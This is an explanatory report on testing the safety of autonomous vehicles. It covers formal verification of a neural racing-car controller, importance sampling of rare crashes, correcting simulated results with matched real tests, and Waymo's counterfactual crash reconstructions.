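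The review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that few researchers have made this kind of check. Of the 61 studies that report more than one of the four kinds of measurement, only nine report at least three, and three report all four. A larger group of 132 studies makes a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but this can mean comparing images or sensor readings without any driving. Only 34 report any safety outcome, such as a collision or a near miss, and eight report a pass or fail result or how often the system had to hand over control.

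The review concludes that the field needs shared sets of paired simulated and physical runs, with counts of how often both pass, both fail, or only one fails. It recommends reporting routine scenarios separately from those close to the pass mark, because a simulator can look accurate just by matching the physical results in easy scenarios. Existing studies offer little material for such a collection, because 80% of them report no public code, data or other test material.

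## A racing car whose neural network controller was formally verified

Track tests and simulations check a controller one run at a time, so they can always miss a dangerous case. Formal verification proves mathematically that no run allowed by a model is unsafe. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, produced such proofs for a small racing car steered by a neural network, then drove the real car to see whether the proofs held in practice.

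The car was an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale vehicle built for autonomous racing. It drove at fixed throttle along a corridor with right-angled turns. Its only sensor was a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many rays. Ten times a second, the network received these distances and chose a steering angle.

### The car, the lidar and the track as equations

A proof needs a precise model of everything in the loop. For the car, the team used a standard simplified model and fitted its constants to the real vehicle:

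dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 (2.4 − v) and dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y are the car's position in metres, v is its speed, θ is its heading and δ is the steering angle. In the third equation, the car's speed rises to a maximum of 2.4 metres per second. The model ignores sideways slip, which is small at that speed.

The track is a set of straight walls, so the car's position fixes its perpendicular distance d from each one. If a ray meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the lidar should read

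r = d / cos φ

up to a maximum of 5 metres. This simple formula causes much of the difficulty. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away. Turning a ray from 0 to 1 degree changes the reading by about a tenth of a millimetre, but turning it from 80 to 81 degrees changes it by 47 centimetres. A little uncertainty about the car's heading therefore becomes a lot of uncertainty about what the network receives. Near a corner, a ray might also hit either of two walls, and the proof has to follow both possibilities.

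### Computing every state the car can reach

Write s for the car's state (position, speed and heading), h for the lidar formula, π for the network and f for the car's movement over one time step. The closed loop is then

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(h(sₖ))).

A simulation starts from one state and applies this rule repeatedly. A verifier starts from a set of states, R₀, and computes the set R₁ of all states that can follow, then R₂, and so on. If none of these reachable sets contains a state too close to a wall, no run of the model that starts in R₀ can get too close.

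The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable when the controller is a neural network. Verifiers instead compute a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one. The proof succeeds if this larger set stays clear of the walls. If it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach the states that touch the wall.

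Consider a car that must stay within 30 centimetres of the middle of a straight corridor. It starts up to 10 centimetres to either side, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its distance from the middle. A crude verifier records the range of possible positions and the range of possible commands, then adds the two:

| Step | Computed positions | Computed commands | Positions the car can really reach |
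|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 cm | −5 to 5 cm | −10 to 10 cm |
| 1 | −15 to 15 cm | −7.5 to 7.5 cm | −5 to 5 cm |
| 2 | −22.5 to 22.5 cm | −11.25 to 11.25 cm | −2.5 to 2.5 cm |
| 3 | −33.75 to 33.75 cm | | −1.25 to 1.25 cm |

The real car moves toward the middle, but the computed set grows past the 30-centimetre limit by the third step. The crude method does not track how the command depends on the car's position, so it includes cases where the car is on the far left and steers further left, which this controller never does.

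Splitting the starting range into slices restores much of that link. For cars that start 8 to 10 centimetres to the left, the command is between 4 and 5 centimetres to the right, so the next position is between 3 and 6 centimetres to the left. After three steps, these cars are between −2.25 and 4.5 centimetres. All ten slices stay well inside the limit, and together they prove the car safe for three steps, though this takes ten calculations instead of one.

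### Which controllers the tool could verify

The team set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. They trained twelve networks to drive using 21 lidar rays, six with DDPG, a trial-and-error algorithm, and six with TD3, a later variant meant to make training more stable. Each network had two layers of either 64 or 128 neurons.

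Ivanov and colleagues verified seven of the twelve controllers with their tool Verisig. They cut the starting range into 40 or 100 slices, and each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. For four of the other controllers, Verisig had not finished after 10 hours on thinner slices, and for the fifth it crashed. None of these five results shows that a controller is unsafe.

With 41 rays, the tool handled one of two networks, though 2 of the 100 slices were unfinished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it handled neither. The team put the limit at about 40 rays, whereas a typical scan has 1,081. The network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time. The car and the lidar took most of the rest, because the number of wall combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

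### What happened in the real corridor

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray bounces off such a surface and does not return, the lidar detects nothing there. The team drove each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered, then ten more times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

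| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

According to the proofs, the seven verified controllers should never have crashed. They crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. One controller crashed in all ten of its runs with the surfaces uncovered.

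With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%, so the proof did not help identify the safer controllers. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance when the corridor resembles the model, but these results suggest only that the model was roughly right in the covered corridor. The remaining crashes there came from lidar faults that the covering had not eliminated.

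The training algorithm affected safety far more than whether a controller had been verified. Uncovering the surfaces barely affected the TD3 controllers, while the safe runs of the DDPG controllers fell from 54 to 22 out of 60. There was a slight hint of this difference in the verification results, because the two verified DDPG controllers needed thinner slices than the TD3 ones, which can mean that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. But the results predicted the safety of individual controllers poorly. Two DDPG networks that the tool could not verify at all were safe in eight of their ten runs with the surfaces uncovered.

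The team then made five rays near the corner go missing at random in simulation. The four controllers they tried were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered corridor, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. The simulator reproduced the problem well enough to rank the controllers correctly, but the team knew what to add only after seeing real crashes. They also tried to train a network that could handle the missing rays, but failed.

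### What a proof adds to simulation

A proof covers every case that a model allows, whereas simulation only samples them. If 1,000 simulated runs from random starting points end without a crash, the 3/n rule still allows a crash rate of up to 0.3% in the model. The proof reduces that to zero for the stated starting range and 7 seconds. In the earlier notation, it eliminates S, the failures that the model can produce, but does not address U, the failures that it cannot. For the racing car, U was much larger than S. Replacing 1,000 clean runs with a proof would have removed at most 0.3 percentage points of risk, whereas the verified controllers crashed in 33% of their uncovered runs.

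A proof is more useful when a model's dangerous cases are too rare for sampling to find. Writing one also forces people to state their assumptions exactly. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of single-lane highway driving remains collision-free for a trip of any length. In the process, they found that the written specification and the simulator supplied with the task were inconsistent. After trying to repair the mismatch, they found numerous counterexamples, which they took as a sign of problems in the training simulator.

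### Proving safety with room for error

The main reply to the racing car result is that a proof does not need a perfect model. The verifier can add an unknown disturbance w to every step,

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(h(sₖ))) + w, where |w| ≤ W,

and prove safety for every possible sequence of disturbances up to that size. If the real car never departs from the model by more than W in one step, the proof applies to the real car, whatever the cause of the error. Current tools allow for this as a matter of course. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, for example, include such a disturbance in their definition of the system.

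Whether the proof succeeds depends on W. In the corridor example, the controller halves the car's distance from the middle and the disturbance then adds up to W. If W is 10 centimetres, the largest possible distance grows from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 centimetres but never exceeds 20, so the car always stays within the corridor. If W is 20 centimetres, the largest possible distance grows from 10 to 25 and then 32.5, and the proof fails at the second step because the limit is 30. The largest possible distance approaches 2W, so this controller can tolerate a W of at most 15 centimetres. A developer who measures a larger error has to build a better model, build a controller that corrects more strongly, or accept a wider corridor.

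### Estimating the bound from real runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured W on small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium and on a four-legged robot. They sent a wheeled robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state one time step later with the model's prediction. The largest discrepancy in 600 trials, combining position and heading, was 0.198, which they took as the bound.

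600 trials with no error larger than the bound give 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of steps stay within it, by the same arithmetic as for clean miles on the road. The results of the full set of 2,400 trials were consistent with this.

But the robots had up to 200 steps to reach their goal. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, independently of the others, 63% of full-length runs will exceed it at least once. To be 99% sure that a whole run stays within the bound, the team would have needed about 60,000 trials.

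The bound was also very wide. In one step of 0.033 seconds, the model robot can move less than a centimetre and turn by about a tenth of a radian, so a disturbance of 0.198 can outweigh any command. A worst-case proof would be hopeless because the disturbance could push the robot into an obstacle. Akella and colleagues instead drew disturbances at random and tested the controllers on sampled runs, which supported a claim of at least 99% success in the disturbed model. The real robots then succeeded in all 40 wheeled runs and all 10 four-legged ones. These results are encouraging, but they are compatible with failure rates of up to about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged ones.

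Later work lets the bound vary with the robot's state and command, so it only needs to be wide where the model is poor. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, also allow for randomness. A controller built on their earlier method, which assumed that the same command always has the same effect, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while one built on the new bound collided in none. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours. But the new bound on position hardly varied, and at about 11 centimetres it was far larger than the 1 centimetre that the robot can travel in a step. The formal guarantee also covers only the average path. The team measured the gap between simple equations and a detailed simulator, and left measurements against a real robot to future work.

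All such bounds describe the conditions in which they were measured. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its method could distinguish environments by the size of their sim-to-real gap. A bound measured in a corridor with matt walls would not have revealed the problem in the corridor with reflective walls.

### Why missing lidar rays do not fit a simple bound

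Even a bound measured in the reflective corridor would have helped little. A ray that should read 1 metre reads 5 when it fails to return, so W would have to be at least 4 metres for that ray. If every ray could be wrong by that much at any time, the network could receive almost any scan anywhere on the track, and no controller that relies on lidar alone could pass verification. Simple bounds work for small errors, such as slightly weak brakes, but a model of faults that come and go abruptly has to describe when they occur.

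In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 of the racing car's recorded runs to train a network to predict which rays would fail at each position and heading, and set those rays to the maximum range. They trained a second network to clean up the faulty scans before the controller received them. They then verified that one of the original TD3 controllers, with this addition, could take the turn safely despite the predicted faults.

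The original proof for this controller used 40 slices and took about 90 hours of computing. The new one used 8,236 slices at about three hours each, which would take 2.8 years if run one after another.

The fault model on which the proof relies was also imperfect. In simulation with the predicted faults, three of the four controllers had about the same share of safe runs as on the real car. The fourth crashed in all ten real runs but was safe in 29% of the simulated ones. The team had too little data to set any aside for testing, and did not drive the car with the verified combination.

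Other researchers try to detect faults as they happen. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested a safety monitor on a controller from the 2019 study, either with three or five rays missing or with random noise added to the readings.

### What verification can handle in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest yearly comparison of the field's verification tools. Four tools were tried on 12 problems, including a quadrotor, an adaptive cruise control and a spacecraft docking. The networks had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, compared with the racing car's 21 rays. They received the machine's state directly rather than through a lidar or camera. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one had become much faster.

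The docking problem remains unsolved. Simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set grows too large to be useful, much as in the corridor example. Developers can make verification easier by planning for it during training. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and about 2 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its state.

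A small modelling choice can also change whether a controller passes verification. In a single-pendulum problem, three tools verified a controller that updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth treated the same controller as reacting continuously and found that it failed. Each result can be correct for its own model, so an engineer still has to know which model describes the real equipment.

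*Closing the Loop* reports a newer tool that handled 10 of 12 problems from the 2025 comparison, more than any of the five other tools tested. The largest problem involved an aircraft with 12 state variables. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools do not handle the networks and physics of practical autonomous machines.

Controllers that use cameras are even harder to verify. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that every layer of an image-processing network makes the reachable set looser. A verifier also needs a formula for the image the camera would produce in each state. No such formula exists, so researchers substitute a neural network that generates the image. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett built one in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback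 Systems* (2026). Its inputs are the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions.

On an emergency braking problem with greyscale images, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. The new method, using an older image generator, decided all of them. With colour images and the new generator, it decided more than 80%, and nobody had previously reported results for that case. "Decided" includes states in which the method found a failure, so these figures do not measure how safe the car is. The new generator was trained on simulated camera images, so a proof that relies on it will apply to a real car only if the generator's images match the simulator's and the simulator's match the real camera's.

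## Estimating crash rates by simulating rare events at the University of Michigan

Nobody can yet write a safety proof for a car in city traffic, where some crashes will happen whatever the car does. Developers need to know the crash rate instead, and estimating it takes a lot of driving, even in a simulator. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so a car as safe as they are would go about half a million simulated miles between crashes, and a usable estimate needs dozens of crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cut the number of simulated tests about a thousandfold. Feng and Sun's group at the University of Michigan has since used the approach to estimate the crash rate of a complete open-source driving system.

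### Importance sampling

Suppose another vehicle cuts in hard once every 10,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one of every 100 hard cut-ins. Hard cut-ins then cause one crash per million miles, so a simulation of ordinary traffic would have to run for 10 million miles to produce ten such crashes.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Say the tester puts a hard cut-in into every second mile, which is 5,000 times too often. In 10,000 miles the car meets 5,000 cut-ins and crashes about 50 times. Each crash then counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash, because that is the ratio of the cut-in's real probability to its simulated one. The estimate is

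50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 crash per million miles.

This estimate takes a thousandth of the driving and is more precise because it is based on 50 crashes instead of ten. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 crashes per million miles.

In general, write x for everything the other vehicles do in one test, P(x) for its probability in normal traffic and q(x) for its probability in the altered traffic. The estimated crash probability per test is

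(1/n) Σ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q,

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the crash rate in the unaltered simulated traffic. The one condition is that the altered traffic must never rule out a situation that can cause a crash.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes one crash per million miles when nobody cuts in. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 test miles are free of cut-ins, so the fault has a 0.5% chance of causing a crash during the test. The other 99.5% of the time, the tester reports about one crash per million miles when the true rate is two, with an interval that excludes two. If the fault does cause a crash, that crash has a weight of 2 and the estimate jumps to about 200 per million. The estimate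 would be correct on average over many repetitions of the test programme, but a tester runs it once. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester knows in advance roughly which moments are dangerous.

### Training the traffic on dangerous moments

In the Michigan simulator, many vehicles each choose a manoeuvre ten times a second. The weight of a whole test is a product over all these steps,

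P(x)/q(x) = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the position and speed of every vehicle at step k and uₖ is what the other vehicles do next. If testers altered hundreds of choices, this product would vary so wildly that a handful of tests would decide the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore leave almost all the traffic alone. At a dangerous moment they select the one vehicle that poses the greatest threat, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Everything else follows normal driving behaviour.

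The network learns these probabilities by trial and error, which is difficult when crashes are rare. Nearly all the steps in the training data have no bearing on any crash, and their noise obscures the few that matter. The team uses a method called dense reinforcement learning, which discards every moment when the other vehicles' choices would barely affect the chance of a crash and joins up the moments that remain. They find the dangerous moments with a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. In a separate exercise where the network only had to cause crashes, the standard algorithm learned nothing from the full data but succeeded once the team had removed the harmless steps.

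In the main method, the network receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. A heavy weight means that the test traffic produces that kind of crash too rarely, so the network learns to produce it more often. When the network gathered training data using its own current probabilities, it could improve its score by making heavily weighted crashes even rarer, since a crash that never occurs brings no penalty. The resulting crash rates were too low. The team solved this by gathering all the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre.

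### The speed-up, and a real car in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. That precision requires about 30 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic.

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
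| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These figures exclude the computation for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic also gave accurate results for a second driving model that it had not trained against, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic did. A developer may therefore not have to retrain the traffic for every software update.

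In the track tests, a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove around a 4-kilometre highway loop and around Mcity, the university's urban test site. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator. Roadside radios sent their positions to the car, and the simulated vehicles reacted to the car's real movements after an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car's steering, brakes and computers were real, so this was a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing.

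The larger speed-ups on the tracks came from tests with a simpler traffic model. The team switched to it because they expected the realistic model to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The crash rates they measured therefore apply to that simplified traffic and are weak evidence of how often the car would crash on a public road. The driving software also received the other vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with cameras and lidar, so the tests would have missed a fault like the model car's late detection of obstacles.

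### A crash rate for Autoware in 2026

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) described an earlier version of the method, which used hand-written rules to choose the dangerous manoeuvres. The group later built the method into an open-source simulator, *TeraSim* (2025). Liu, Wang and colleagues then used TeraSim to test a newer version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a virtual Mcity, which took 936 hours on rented servers (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026).

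The University of Michigan team estimated that Autoware would have 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The test laps also exposed a fault that a list of prepared scenarios would probably have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

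Autoware was a fairly easy test of the method. At one crash every 330 miles, it would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so a tester could have measured its crash rate without importance sampling. The method is most useful for cars about as safe as a human driver, which crash far less often.

The team also tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, and it failed eight. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none of the 50 cases at a crosswalk. A car that passes every sampled case for a skill earns a certificate for that skill at a stated confidence level. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), derives this confidence by assuming that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Its worked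 example sets the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case to zero. Most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested lacked this consistency, so the certificate deserves less confidence than its stated level. A Tesla passed all ten cases that the team staged on the physical track, but ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### When the simulated traffic is wrong

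Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning specifically that the estimates have the same expected value as tests in their unaltered simulated traffic. This doesn't show that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic, and importance sampling can't make it more realistic.

Return to the hard cut-ins, which really happen once every 10,000 miles. Suppose the traffic model has them once every 30,000 miles. The tester again puts one into every second mile, and the car again crashes 50 times. But each crash now has a weight of 1/15,000, and the estimate is

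50 × (1/15,000) / 10,000 = 0.33 crashes per million miles.

The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.43. In relative terms it is as narrow as before, and the true value of 1 is far outside it. With a hundred times as many tests, the interval would shrink to 0.32–0.34. Nothing in the tests would look odd, because the cut-ins and the crashes are the same as with the correct model and only the weights differ. If cut-ins cause half of the car's crashes, the estimate of its total crash rate is a third too low.

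Even if Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic had made every kind of danger three times too common, Autoware would still crash more than 300 times as often as a human driver. But an error of that size could overturn a developer's claim to be 20% safer than human drivers.

People may also drive differently around an automated vehicle, as Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. Autoware reacted far too cautiously in 79% of the cut-in cases in its exam, and a car that leaves large gaps could well attract more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did. The correct frequency of cut-ins would then depend on the car under test, and recordings made before its release could not provide it.

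### Checks on the traffic model

The 2023 study built its realistic traffic model from two large Michigan collections of recorded driving. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every manoeuvre a driver might make, based on what drivers in the recordings did. The team then ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and found that the accelerated method gave the same crash rates, crash types and near misses, within the precision of the estimates. This is good evidence that the weighting works. Both sets of tests used the same traffic model, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model has the right number of cut-ins.

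Checking that is hard because recorded driving contains few crashes. Yan and colleagues chose a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, where roadside sensors track every vehicle, and compared about 15,000 simulated hours with five years of police reports. Their model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The rates match partly because the team adjusted a setting in the model, which controls how often a developing conflict may continue into a crash, to fit the real crash rate and crash types.

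They also compared speeds, the distances between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. All three matched well. These measures were apparently not targets of the adjustment, so the match is better evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, at least at that roundabout.

Liu and colleagues' model for Mcity relies more heavily on fitting. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team repeatedly scaled the probabilities of the different driver errors up or down and reran the simulation until the mix of crash types came close to the real one. They report 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match mostly confirms that the fitting worked, though the team says it confirms the model's fidelity. They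 had no real measurements to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

The Michigan average may also be the wrong target for fitting the model, because Mcity has three roundabouts and six signalled junctions on a small site, whereas Michigan's roads include long stretches where little happens. The Ann Arbor roundabout, admittedly one of the worst in the state, has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as the Michigan average. If real traffic on a layout like Mcity's would crash more often than average, fitting the model to the average makes its simulated drivers too careful. Fitting the model to crashes at some junctions and testing whether it predicts crashes at others would be a stronger check.

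Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method, and attribute it to the limited realism of both the sensor data and the simulated drivers. Their Autoware tests, like the 2023 tests, bypassed perception. They also drove the real car around Mcity in virtual traffic and describe its crashes as consistent with the simulated ones, but they don't give a crash rate for the track.

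### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

Testers can also measure a simulator's error directly and subtract it. They run a modest number n of scenarios both in the simulator and in reality, and a much larger number N in the simulator alone. Write Y for the real result of a scenario and f for the simulated one. The corrected estimate of the average real result is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

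the simulated mean plus the average real-minus-simulated difference. If the simulator is too generous by 5 points on average, the second term removes those 5 points, whatever their cause. The simulator doesn't need to be accurate, but the matched scenarios must be a fair sample of the ones that the tester cares about.

The variance of the estimate is

σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_d² is the variance of the differences. Running more simulations shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second untouched. The real tests alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the simulator helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do. When real and simulated results are equally spread out, σ_d² is 2(1 − ρ)σ_Y², where ρ is the correlation between them, and the simulator helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

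Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried a version of this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them in a container. They tested a controller trained only to pick up a tomato and a general-purpose one fine-tuned on seven objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, using 60 matched trials and 700 to 2,100 extra simulated ones.

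| Controller | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the single-task controller, the extra simulations alone gave an average score of 0.17. The simulator had scored 0.06 too low on the matched objects, so the corrected estimate is 0.23. The variances suggest that the correction could have reduced the number of real trials needed by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used a cautious method whose intervals are valid even for small samples.

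That guarantee also assumes the matched objects and the extra simulated ones come from the same population. In the experiment, the extra objects came from online libraries of 3D models, because nobody has a large collection of real objects with matching digital copies. Self-driving companies have an advantage because they can reconstruct their own recorded drives.

At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, did this for a self-driving car. They rebuilt 138 real junction drives in a simulator, ran the same driving software in it, and added 781 simulated drives. Their estimator multiplies the simulated results by a coefficient chosen to minimize the variance, which becomes

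(σ_Y²/n) · (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)).

A useless simulator has a correlation ρ of zero, and it does no harm if the tester knows the right coefficient. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995, and the 138 matched drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone would have. For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%.

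In practice, testers have to estimate the coefficient and the variance from the same few matched runs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals may be too narrow. In experiments where the true value was known, they found that these intervals could cover it less often as the number of simulated runs grew. Their more cautious intervals seem better for a safety claim, even though they save fewer real tests.

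### Why matched tests say little about rare failures

The last row of the robot table comes closest to a safety problem because the controller almost always succeeded, and the simulator did not help there. When nearly every real trial succeeds, the real scores hardly vary, and a few runs that wrongly fail in the simulator add more noise than the correction removes. Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and leave rare, severe events to future work.

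The limit follows from the same 3/n rule that applies to clean miles. Let g be the probability that a randomly chosen scenario is a false pass. If n matched tests produce no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on g is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 tests. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus g. With 300 matched tests and a simulated rate of one failure per million scenarios, the upper bound on the real rate would therefore still be about one failure per hundred.

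Bringing g down to one in a million would take 3 million matched tests, but 3 million real runs with almost no failures would support nearly the same claim without a simulator. The variance formula can make too few tests look sufficient. If all 300 pairs agree, every difference is zero, so the estimated σ_d² is zero and the correction appears perfectly precise. Badithela and colleagues avoid this error by using a method that accounts for the full range of possible scores.

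A very high correlation would not be enough for fatal crashes either. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 cuts the number of real tests about a hundredfold. The 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock give for estimating a human-level fatality rate to within 20% would fall to 88 million. Testers would also need many real fatal crashes with simulated counterparts to establish that the correlation for fatal crashes was that high.

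Matched tests are much more useful when testers focus them on a known danger. Suppose they stage 300 hard cut-ins on a track, chosen at random from the kinds that occur in traffic, and the simulator's result matches the real car's every time. False passes then make up at most 1% of hard cut-ins. Since hard cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles, false passes can add at most one unpredicted crash per million miles, about half the overall American crash rate. A car would have to drive about 3 million miles on ordinary roads to encounter as many hard cut-ins.

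This bound depends on the traffic data. If hard cut-ins are three times as common as estimated, the bound rises to three crashes per million miles. It also covers only cut-ins, so pedestrians, junctions and every other known danger would need their own matched tests. To lower the bound for cut-ins to the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, testers would have to stage about 27,500 of them without any disagreement. The team that tested the Lincoln in California completed about 25 track runs in half a day, and at that rate the cut-ins would take 1,100 half-days.

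## Waymo's simulated comparisons with human drivers

The Michigan team generated its crashes in simulated traffic. Waymo has also tested whether its software would have avoided crashes that really happened. In this method, called counterfactual simulation, engineers reconstruct a real crash, replace one of the drivers with the automated system, and run the events again. They can also put a model of a human driver in the same place, as a benchmark for the automated system.

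The scenarios are real, so nobody has to invent dangerous situations. But the result depends on how accurate the reconstruction and the simulator are, and any comparison with a human also depends on how fast the simulated human driver reacts. In January 2026 Waymo used a model of a human driver to defend its car's behaviour after the car struck a child near a school.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

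In 2021 Waymo published a counterfactual study of fatal crashes in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where its taxis were already running. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, restates the results and adds a comparison with a model of a human driver. All four authors worked at Waymo.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The team obtained records for 92 and reconstructed 91. An outside engineering firm did the reconstructions without knowing who wanted them or why, so it had no reason to favour Waymo's car. The team then kept only crashes involving cars and light trucks that were not towing anything, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, which left 72. In some of these, the simulated car could take either driver's place, which gave 91 roles to simulate.

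In 52 of these roles, the simulated car replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action started the conflict, for example by running a red light. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that action. When the records did not show which of two drivers had run a red light, the team treated the simulated car as the responder, which is the harder role.

The simulated car drove as it normally would, so it kept to the speed limit even where the original driver had been speeding. A slower car might reach the junction after the other vehicle had gone and be credited with avoiding a crash it never faced, so the team shifted the timing to make both vehicles approach the crash point together. The simulator also added noise to the sensor data and set each software module's delay to a length that the module exceeds only 5% of the time.

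| Role | Simulated | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or swerving | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

The car avoided 100% of the crashes in the initiator role and 82% in the responder role. In three of the seven remaining collisions, another vehicle hit it from behind. The other four happened at junctions.

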